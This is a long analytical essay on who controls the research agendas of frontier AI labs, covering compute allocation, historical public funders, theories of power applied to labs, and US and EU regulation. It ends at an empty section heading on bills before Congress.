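# Who Sets the Research Agenda for Frontier AI: Governments, Boards, Companies, Funders and Investors

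## What a research agenda is and who could set it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the research that produces them. A few companies, called frontier labs, train these models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. All of them depend on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Compute is scarce, so someone in each lab has to decide how much goes to building a larger model and how much to making models safe.

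OpenAI made one such decision in public. In July 2023 it set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen people familiar with the team that it never got anything close to that. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and between reviews the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra "flex" capacity. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people. An online summary of a later New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, puts the team's share at between one and two percent, often on the oldest hardware.

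Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped to decide them. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team and had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for its compute. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, though Jan Leike, the other co-leader, wrote publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had not told the team how to count the promised 20 percent. If most of it could come in the fourth year, the company had until 2027 to provide it.

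A research agenda is the set of questions an organisation or field works on, their order of priority, the pace of the work, and what is left out. Labs seldom publish one, and the closest thing to a written version is how they divide their compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) sorts a lab's compute into three uses: capability research, safety research and serving customers. These compete for the same chips, and Anthropic has described its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". Developing new training methods also uses this compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods and found that, among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year.

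Outsiders rarely see how a lab divides its compute. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposed that labs report how they allocate compute. It also gave a first figure of its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. The figure is self-reported and covers one week at one company. It also depends on what counts as safety research, which can itself make models more capable. A question may also rank high on the agenda but hardly show in the figures because it needs little compute.

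### Direction, project, pace and release

People who argue about who controls AI research often have different decisions in mind. Four kinds of decision need to be separated, because different people can make each one.

The direction is the broad choice of problems and approaches. For example, when Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that the company would put much more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. A project is a single experiment or line of work within a direction, such as the Superalignment team's attempt to have a weaker model control a stronger one. Whoever sets a direction may leave the choice of projects entirely to the researchers. But a manager who refuses compute to one project after another changes the direction without announcing it.

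Pace is how fast capabilities advance. In Gan's model, a lab can change the direction of its research without changing its pace. If the lab does more safety research with compute taken from serving customers, new capabilities still arrive on their original dates. If it takes the compute from capability research, they arrive later, and the length of the delay depends on how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan makes the speed of progress proportional to (*xK*)^*ε*, where *K* is the lab's total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and *ε* is a number between 0 and 1. If *ε* is one half, halving the share cuts the speed to about 71 percent (1/√2) of what it was. Gan assumes the value of *ε*, and the model's conclusions about who should pay for safety are sensitive to it.

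In 2026 the labs began to treat the pace of development as a separate decision. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some frontier training that summer while Anthropic saw no need to. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs bind themselves to common limits on capability and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. From Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

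Wanting a slower pace does not guarantee getting one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). This does not show that Amodei tried to slow the company and failed, because his appeal was to the whole industry and came in the middle of METR's eleven-week review. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning behind the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

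Release is the decision to let customers or the public use a finished model. It gets the most political attention, but authority over release need not include authority over research. By the time a model is ready for release, the lab has already chosen the research questions and used the compute. The lab can also keep using a model it has not released. Anthropic says its Claude models increasingly help develop their successors, so a government that delayed a model's release by several months might reduce the company's revenue without stopping its research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) treat delaying deployment and shifting compute as separate measures. In their example of a compute shift, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's compute.

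Power over release could still affect research. A lab that expected a refusal might drop a line of work early or add tests it would otherwise skip. But the legal power alone does not show that people inside the lab expected a refusal.

### The parties

Eight kinds of party could plausibly shape these choices. Each has something the research needs, or can put something in its way.

| Party | What it can supply | What it can withhold or impose |
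|---|---|---|
| Governments | Contracts, permits, legal protection | Permission; duties to test, report or stop |
| Company boards and trusts | Approval of strategy, choice of chief executive | Approval; dismissal of the chief executive |
| Executives | Compute budgets, posts, priorities | Any of these, one request at a time |
| Research staff | Ideas, skill, a sense of what is feasible | Their labour, which they can take to a rival |
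| Investors | Capital | Further capital; consent, where a contract requires it |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Compute | Capacity, delivery dates, favourable prices |
| Public research agencies | Grants, shared machines, expert reviews | Renewal of a grant; access to machines |
| Philanthropies | Money for work that no customer will buy | Renewal of a grant |

The same organisation can appear in several rows. Some labs mainly rent their compute from other companies, and Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to the headline of Forlini (2026). Some commercial partners are also shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes a class of stock that has almost no voting rights and is held mainly by "strategic business partners". If those partners influence research, they do so by means other than shareholder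 votes.

A contract can influence a research agenda. OpenAI's charter once committed it to hand over resources to any competitor that was closer to building safe general AI. According to the summary of Farrow and Marantz's article, Amodei, then at OpenAI, found that the 2019 deal with Microsoft let it block mergers, which in effect cancelled the promise even though the clause was still in the charter.

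A party can also withhold more when its members act together. OpenAI's staff rebelled together in November 2023, and Altman got his job back. When Leike and other safety researchers left one by one in the following months, OpenAI reassigned the remaining members of their team.

Governments may choose not to use their powers. Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight. Philanthropy can pay for outside scrutiny but cannot provide the access it requires. METR relies on donations and takes no fee from the labs, but it saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic invited it to.

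### Public patrons before the companies

Companies have not always been the ones able to set the agenda. A foundation funded the field's first deliberate attempt to set one. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a summer workshop at Dartmouth, where scholars would "create a research agenda for AI", in the words of the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A sceptical foundation officer made them widen the list of participants before the foundation granted $7,500.

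Military funding soon exceeded this. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for most of the early work of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. In 1962 the US defence department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened an office for information processing, and from the 1960s through the 1990s the agency provided the bulk of American support for AI. These military funders chose the institutions and the broad field, but researchers chose most of the projects. ARPA justified its spending by the need for better command-and-control systems, but it defined its interests so broadly that leading researchers did not have to aim for immediate applications during their first ten to fifteen years of funding. One large project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Newell later stressed that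 his work with Simon had followed the agenda of their business school, regardless of who funded it.

In Britain, a public funder was more directive. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill to survey AI. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* explains that the survey was meant to help the council decide on requests for money. One pressure on the council was that the AI group at Edinburgh wanted the American computer that most US researchers used, according to the overview that accompanies the *Lighthill 1973 Report*. Lighthill's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, offered only a view of how the subject "appears to a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. It gave credit to factory automation and to the use of computers in psychology and neurology. It was far more dismissive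 of AI research for its own sake, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025).

British AI research slowed sharply after the report came out in 1973, and histories of the field commonly blame Lighthill. But the historian Agar (2020) writes in *What is science for?* that the council had steered this apparently independent reviewer beforehand. Agar also notes that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The report may therefore have reflected the council's doubts as much as Lighthill's. Lighthill later maintained that it had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by sidelining the group's best-known figure, Donald Michie. The council, not the researchers under review, chose the reviewer and framed the question.

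In the 1980s DARPA, too, tied its money more closely to results. Its plan of October 1983, *Strategic Computing*, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for critical problems in defence. EPFL's reference entry on the programme puts its cost at $1 billion over ten years and says Japan's state computing project prompted it. The computer scientist Robert Kahn thought it rather futile to name applications in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to do so, and he won the money in Washington, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*. The agenda was now partly shaped by what would persuade DARPA's own funders. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes an application meant to appeal to each military service: self-driving vehicles for the Army, programs to help manage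 a battle for the Navy, and a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force.

AI research moved into company laboratories more quickly after 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought the Toronto researchers' firm in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Myers West argues in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a handful of firms have since shaped careers, prestige at conferences and ideas of what counts as leading work. The short essay, by a critic of the industry, does not measure this influence. Barkett (2026) goes further in *The Compulsory Imaginary* and places AI companies in a position like that of states, defining what advanced AI is for but without formal democratic accountability. Barkett relies on two essays by chief executives, which are good evidence of the authority these executives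 claim but weaker evidence of what their companies do.

### The question, and why a chart will not answer it

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues complain that the international AI summits of 2023 spent their time on safety testing and passed over the more basic question of "Who defines the agenda of ‘frontier AI’ innovation?" The full question is which of the eight parties decides what frontier AI research covers, how fast it proceeds and what it leaves out.

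Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, and Anthropic's registration statement describes in unusual detail who holds it. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. A company that the founders own will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. These rights matter, but a reader could not work out from them that safety research would get 6 percent of research compute in a week of July, who proposed that figure, or who might have objected. The power these rights give also depends on who acts together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

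Real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, can be held by people lower down in a company, such as the executives who turned down flex requests at OpenAI, or by a supplier or funder outside it. Some choices also leave no trace of a decision. Kahn's sources could describe the requests that OpenAI's leaders refused, but they could say much less about the experiments that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

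## Theories of power and the evidence each one calls for

*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) pointed out that sociologists who studied power in individual American towns consistently found that a few people held it, while political scientists consistently found it spread widely. The split followed the researchers' training, which suggests that their methods decided part of the answer. The same could happen in a study of frontier labs. Someone who counts board votes will probably name different people from someone who asks why certain experiments never came up, so it would help to decide beforehand what each theory would lead an observer to see at a lab and what would count against it.

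### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how a person with the right to decide can lose effective control to a subordinate who knows more. They call the person with the right the principal and the subordinate the agent. The pair could be a board and its management, or a chief executive and the head of a division. The model runs in four steps:

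1. The two parties face several possible projects, which look alike at first. Each project would bring the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as better career prospects. For each party at least one project would turn out badly, so neither wants to choose blindly.
2. Both investigate, at some cost in effort. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Otherwise they learn nothing.
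3. An agent who has learned something proposes the project he likes best.
4. An informed principal picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposed. An uninformed principal accepts his proposal, because she might do worse by choosing for herself.

Suppose *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.8. The principal always has the formal right to decide, but she makes the choice only 10 percent of the time. The agent makes it when he is informed and she is not, which happens 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8). In the remaining 18 percent (0.9 × 0.2), neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

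With the same numbers, that right may be worth little. If the agent held it instead, he would choose whenever he was informed and take the principal's suggestion whenever only she was. The outcome could differ only when both were informed, which happens 8 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.8), and only if they preferred different projects. Suppose the agent's favourite project brings the principal, on average, half of her best possible profit, a fraction Aghion and Tirole call *α*. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect 46 percent of the best profit if she holds the right and 42 percent if he does. This comparison keeps *E* and *e* fixed. In the full model, an agent who receives the right investigates harder because nobody can overrule him, and the principal may gain more from his extra effort than she loses by giving up control.

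Overload moves real authority downwards, because a principal with many teams to supervise has less time for each. If *E* fell to 0.05 and *e* stayed at 0.8, the agent would decide 76 percent of the time. In practice his share would rise further, since an agent who expects less interference investigates more. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded, in the sense that, with everyone's effort held constant, its last subordinate brings in too little to justify the supervision he needs. Overload makes it believable that the principal won't interfere, whereas a boss who only promised to stay away would be tempted to come back and check.

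Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal starts investigating a proposal only when it arrives, and checking it delays a product that a rival will soon make obsolete. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops checking and approves. A lab that expects competitors to overtake its AI model within months should therefore review proposals quickly and accept most of them.

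The principal also checks less when she and the agent share interests. If *α* is high enough, she approves without looking. The agent then has nearly all the real authority but uses it much as she would have. A board that approves everything may know very little or may agree with its management, and the approval rate cannot show which.

An agent may also prefer to keep the principal ignorant. Suppose he knows something from the start that would make her investigation easier. In the model, he gains by telling her only if her favourite project would give him more than a fraction *e* of the benefit he would get from his own. If *e* is 0.8, her project would have to give him more than 80 percent of that benefit.

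If this theory is right, directors at a frontier lab will approve nearly everything management brings them and intervene mainly where they have their own source of information. Senior leaders will keep control of decisions that affect several divisions, since a division's manager has little reason to consider the effects on others, and will delegate decisions that mostly concern one division. Because compute given to one team is unavailable to the others, leaders will control compute budgets while researchers choose experiments. This is at least consistent with what happened at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team's requests for extra capacity went up to the company's leaders.

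Evidence against the model would include directors who often rewrote proposals without any expert help of their own, or a board that hired its own technical staff and still accepted proposals it now knew it disliked. But a principal who lacks information can still have power. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would harm her and the agent can prove which ones, she can refuse to approve any project until he proves that it would not harm her. A board that demanded proof of safety before each training run would be using its authority in this way, even if it did not know which run was best.

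Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, looking at whom the decisions benefit, finding out whom people in the organisation court, and sending out questionnaires. They warn that a count of overrulings misses the proposals that people held back because they expected a refusal. Asking people how much power they have also looks like a poor way to measure it. In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) questioned twelve decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society. Senior people tended to feel more powerful within their institutions, yet people with relatively little power reported a similar level of personal empowerment. Twelve people, none of them identified as working at a frontier lab, cannot establish a general pattern.

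### Owners, managers and public funders

Shareholders are principals too. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that large American companies had so many small shareholders that managers controlled the companies in practice. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests why. If a hundred equal owners share the profit, each bears the full cost of any investigating they do but receives a hundredth of the gain, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Unless the cost of investigating rises very steeply with effort, the owners as a group end up less well informed than a single owner would be.

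If this theory describes a frontier lab, its managers should be able to choose research that most shareholders would not have chosen, and selling shares to the public should not reduce that freedom. If managers reversed a research decision because shareholders threatened to vote against them or sell, that would be evidence against the theory. Scattered shares are not enough to show that managers are in control, because one investor's contract may contain a veto, and votes may be far more concentrated than shares. Berle and Means put companies that a small group controlled through a legal device, such as non-voting stock, in a separate category. Anthropic looks closer to that category, because the founders' company will have a majority on most matters.

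David Guston and Dietmar Braun applied the same reasoning to public science. A government usually cannot judge the research it pays for, so it has to trust scientists to pick promising questions and work on them honestly. Guston focused on organisations that reassure both sides, such as offices that investigate research misconduct. Braun added the funding agency as a third party. The agency gets its money and goals from politicians but needs scientists to write and review proposals, so it may come to serve the scientists it is supposed to steer.

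To test this, an observer would compare what a funder asked for, what applicants promised and what they then did. ARPA's early AI programme shows why all three matter, since it had a military justification but let researchers choose their projects freely. New wording in grant proposals may therefore be only relabelling. If researchers dropped one line of work and took up another when a programme changed, that would be better evidence of the funder's control. The theory fits universities and grant-funded evaluators better than the labs themselves, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

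### Dependence on outside resources

An organisation may also comply with outsiders who have no right to give it orders. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, examined how outside constraints shape what organisations do, with case studies of Israeli managers and American defence contractors under government pressure. Their work rests on the idea that one party has power over another if it controls something the other values and cannot get elsewhere. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace this idea to the sociologist Richard Emerson.

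A very large investment gives its provider little leverage if three other investors would gladly take its place. Dependence can also run in both directions. General Motors relied on Fisher Body for car bodies, and Fisher relied on General Motors to buy them. A cloud company that builds data centres for a single lab could similarly come to depend on that lab's business.

Davis and Cobb reduce the theory to advice that managers should secure what they need through the arrangement that constrains them least. Finding a second supplier reduces independence only slightly. Joining an industry association reduces it somewhat more, followed by forming an alliance, giving the supplier a seat on the board, and merging. On this theory, a lab that relies on one cloud company should look for another, and its research should become freer once it finds one. If the lab then resumed work that the first supplier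 disliked, that would support the theory. If its agenda stayed the same however many suppliers it had, compute would be an expense but would not give suppliers control over the research.

The original evidence was weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. As Davis and Cobb explain, the early studies compared whole industries, and a pattern among industries need not hold for the companies in them. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that how often competitors shared directors varied with how concentrated their industry was. But American law had banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914, so the pattern probably arose because the data put very different businesses, such as DuPont and Avon, into one broad industry. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) addresses the complaint that the theory has become little more than an "appealing metaphor". Writers on AI invite the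 same complaint when they call compute a form of power without naming a decision that it changed.

### Who wins open disputes

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed studying power by starting from decisions. By his definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured this as the probability that B acts if A intervenes, minus the probability that B acts if A does not. In his example, a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 percent, so Dahl's power over whether the student reads the book is 0.98.

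Suppose a lab goes ahead with 90 percent of its planned training runs when the safety staff raise no objection and with 85 percent when they do. On Dahl's measure, the staff's power to stop a run is 0.05. This figure is valid only if the two groups of runs are otherwise alike, which is unlikely because the staff will object to the riskier ones.

Dahl adds two warnings that apply to the labs. First, a company president may announce every new policy and have everyone comply, even though the head of sales proposed each one, so an observer needs to know who proposed what, and when. Second, amounts of power over different things cannot be added up. Dahl could get ten students to attend an examination, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He saw no sensible way to say which of them had more power. Likewise, a government's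 power to delay a model's release and an executive's power to refuse compute cannot be measured on a single scale.

*Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl's later study of New Haven, applied this approach. Lukes (2021) recounts in *Power*, first published in 1974, that Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and political nominations. He recorded who had proposed the winning option, who had vetoed someone else's and whose proposals had failed, and counted each as a success or a defeat. Different people prevailed in different areas. To apply the method to a lab, a researcher would list contested decisions about direction, projects, pace and release, using records of each party's position made before the outcome was known. A party said to rule the lab should win most of the disputes that matter, and frequent defeats would refute the claim.

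People who get the outcome they wanted have not always caused it. If an investor and a chief executive both want a product and either could have secured it alone, then, as Lukes points out, neither changed the result. Someone who always gets their way may even have little power. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, give the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. All of them become law, but Congress has shaped them in advance. A board would have the same influence over an executive who brought it only proposals it was sure to like.

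### Questions kept off the agenda

Bachrach and Baratz thought that Dahl's method missed much of what power does. Values, customary rules and existing relations of power can prevent a grievance from ever becoming an issue that someone has to decide. They called this nondecision-making. Their example came from a study of a small American town, given the pseudonym Springdale, where school administrators had serious complaints. The town settled everything by unanimous vote, rural values prevailed, and few leading posts went to professionals, so the administrators kept their complaints to themselves.

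In a later book, which Lukes quotes at length, Bachrach and Baratz described several points at which a demand can fail. It may be dropped before anyone voices it, remain private, never reach the people who decide, or fail when it is due to be carried out. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute may have failed at that last stage. A lab could also block questions much earlier by requiring every proposal to name the product it would improve. Researchers would soon stop proposing work that had no product to name, so managers would not need to reject it.

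The evidence to look for is a private complaint and a rule or habit that discourages people from making it openly. Withdrawn drafts, internal messages and interviews with former staff could show both. People may also stay silent for other reasons. Bachrach and Baratz reserve the word "power" for cases in which someone gives way for fear of losing something, so they would not count a researcher who dropped a project because the manager's reasons were convincing. They believed that close observation could usually distinguish fear from persuasion, much as courts infer intent from conduct. If researchers had an open channel for raising a question and no reason to fear using it, but still did not raise it, the most likely explanation would be that they did not care about it.

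*Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), Bachrach and Baratz's reply to a critic, argues that power in a reasonably stable society belongs mainly to those who shape its norms, institutions and procedures, more than to those who take decisions or set agendas. In AI research, that would mean studying the people who design benchmarks and promotion criteria.

### Shaping what people want

Lukes thought even this was too narrow, since it still required somebody to have a grievance. He argued that the most effective power prevents grievances by leading people to want what suits the powerful, or to see no alternative to it. In his definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B against B's real interests, which are what B would choose if free of A's power. At a lab, this would mean researchers who never ask for a slower pace or a different approach because years of hiring, praise and promotion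 have taught them not to want one.

Before Lukes's book appeared, defenders of Dahl's approach had objected that nobody can study what does not happen. Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, observed that every event has infinitely many alternatives and asked which of them should count. He thought it inappropriate for outsiders to choose outcomes that a town's residents had not pursued. Raymond Wolfinger added that if people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone exercised power over them or the theory was wrong, and the observer cannot tell which.

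Lukes answers that a thing may exist even if it is hard to detect. He also requires anyone who claims to have found it to give grounds for believing that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and to identify how someone prevented this. Dahl's method depends on a similar assumption about what would otherwise have happened. The assumption is easy to justify in an open dispute, because the loser has said what they wanted.

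Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution met both requirements, in Lukes's view. Crenson compared two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did not act until 1962. US Steel hardly intervened. Its executives agreed that pollution was terrible but did nothing, and the company's reputation kept others from raising the subject. Interviews with leaders in 51 cities supported the wider claim that pollution rarely became an issue where people thought industry was powerful. However, Gary also differed from East Chicago in having a strong party organisation, which Crenson considered part of the explanation.

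The argument about Gary rests on the safe assumption that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if cleaner air does not put them out of work. In frontier AI, well-informed people disagree about whether labs should slow down, so an observer cannot assume that researchers would want this if their employers had no power over them. Lukes suggests watching what people do when power over them weakens or they get a chance to escape it. He cites the Czechs in 1968, and the members of India's lowest castes who converted to religions that promised equality. For AI, one could look at what researchers study after they leave a lab, or what they propose when a grant comes without conditions. But researchers who leave may have disagreed with the lab all along, so their choices are weak evidence of what colleagues who stayed would choose.

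If competition forced every lab to go as fast as it could, nobody would be exercising power over the pace. For Lukes, power implies that people could have acted differently, even if only within limits. OpenAI's partial training pause in 2026, which Anthropic did not match, suggests that the leaders of rival labs have some room to choose. Lukes also holds people responsible for effects they did not know about, if they could have found out.

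Expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, may be an example of power over what people want. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about a distant and vaguely defined future sustain investment and attention because nobody can check them now. The paper adds that these promises also make regulation look obsolete and private companies seem the natural choice to be in charge. It draws on statements and documents from leading figures in AGI but does not test whether those statements changed what any researcher wanted to study.

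A simpler explanation is that the evidence persuaded people. Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion counts as power, since the person persuaded accepts the reasons freely. Belsunces Gonçalves relies partly on doubts that AGI is feasible, and AI progress in 2026 has weakened those doubts. The power explanation would be stronger if researchers' expectations about AGI depended more on their employer or funder than on new results. It would be weaker if old papers and interviews showed that they expected AGI before any lab hired them.

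### Matching theories to data

Several of these theories can be true of the same lab, since each concerns a different way of affecting research. The table lists the evidence that a claim based on each theory would need.

| Theory | Observation required | Suitable data | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and real authority: Aghion and Tirole | People with the right to decide accept proposals they cannot judge, and overrule more when they know more | Board papers, origins of proposals, directors' access to experts | Taking frequent approval as proof of ignorance, when the parties may agree |
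| Separation of ownership from control: Berle and Means | Managers pursue research that owners would not choose, and owners do not stop them | Share registers, voting rights, investor contracts | Counting shareholders and overlooking special votes or vetoes |
| Delegated science funding: Guston, Braun | Research departs from, or moves towards, what the funder asked for | Calls for proposals, grant applications, later results | Mistaking new wording for new research |
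| Resource dependence: Pfeffer and Salancik | Research changes when a supplier becomes easier or harder to replace | Supply contracts, dates of new deals, compute records | Judging leverage by the size of a payment |
| Open disputes: Dahl | One party regularly prevails over others who wanted something else | Dated records of proposals, objections and outcomes | Ignoring proposals that people adjusted or dropped in advance |
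| Non-decisions: Bachrach and Baratz | A private grievance exists, and a rule or expectation keeps it from becoming an issue | Withdrawn drafts, internal messages, interviews with former staff | Treating every unstudied question as a suppressed one |
| Shaping of wants: Lukes | People want something else once they are free of the influence, and a known mechanism explains the change | Career histories, choices under unconditional grants, comparisons between labs | Substituting the observer's preferences for other people's interests |

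## What governments may require, delay or forbid

Laws are the easiest evidence of power to collect, because governments publish them. They are also easy to overrate. A statute with heavy fines may cover only products on sale and leave alone the research behind them. An inventory of public powers should therefore record three things about each law, order or agreement:

- whether it binds companies now, or is still a bill, a draft or a promise
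- whether it applies to research, to training a model, to a lab's internal use of the model, or only to release
- whether it lets officials start work, demand information, delay something or forbid it

A reasonable hypothesis is that governments' powers apply mostly to the release of models, and that officials can deny a lab permission to do something but cannot require it to do particular research. A rule limiting how fast a lab developed new models would be an exception, as would one requiring it to study a particular problem.

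### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 appears to fit the hypothesis. Article 2 exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on other models before they reach the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

Later provisions narrow this exemption. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Labs reserve compute for large training runs in advance, so they will often know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, so the duty to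 assess and reduce serious risks begins well before release.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that is never released. According to the Act's preamble, its rules for models do not apply to one that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab that kept its best model for its own research could try to rely on this exemption.

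Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents under the EU AI Act, run its own evaluation of a model, and make a company restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a systemic risk, which could force a lab to do safety work it had not planned. But the Act does not let the Commission choose a lab's research topics or limit its spending on new capabilities.

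California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must also report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents within 15 days. They must regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Most laws don't cover internal use, and although SB 53 keeps the office informed about it, the office cannot stop it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared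 with what a frontier lab spends on compute.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

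Officials have tried to regulate training more directly. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to have a safety protocol and the ability to carry out a full shutdown before they began training a large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned or ongoing large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

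### Voluntary arrangements with the White House

Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. That power comes from trade law, so an inventory that covered only AI laws would miss it. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

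On 29 September 2026 Trump and a group of chief executives agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, outside evaluation, and a progress review by an independent board committee. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories and notes that nobody announced a means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes it as a set of voluntary standards.

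The accord initially set no deadlines. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, then agreed on some dates with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the board committee's review. There is no deadline for completing an audit. (Stan lists SpaceX among the companies, where Duball lists xAI.)

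These promises give officials slightly more initiative than the binding laws do. A roadmap for safety controls is part of a research agenda, and a White House deadline may move that work forward. But the companies will write the roadmaps and minimum standards themselves, and they face no penalty for missing a date. Staffing and compute records from before and after September could show whether any lab started work that it would not otherwise have done by then. An announcement of a new team would not be enough, since a company can rename an old one.

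### Bills before Congress

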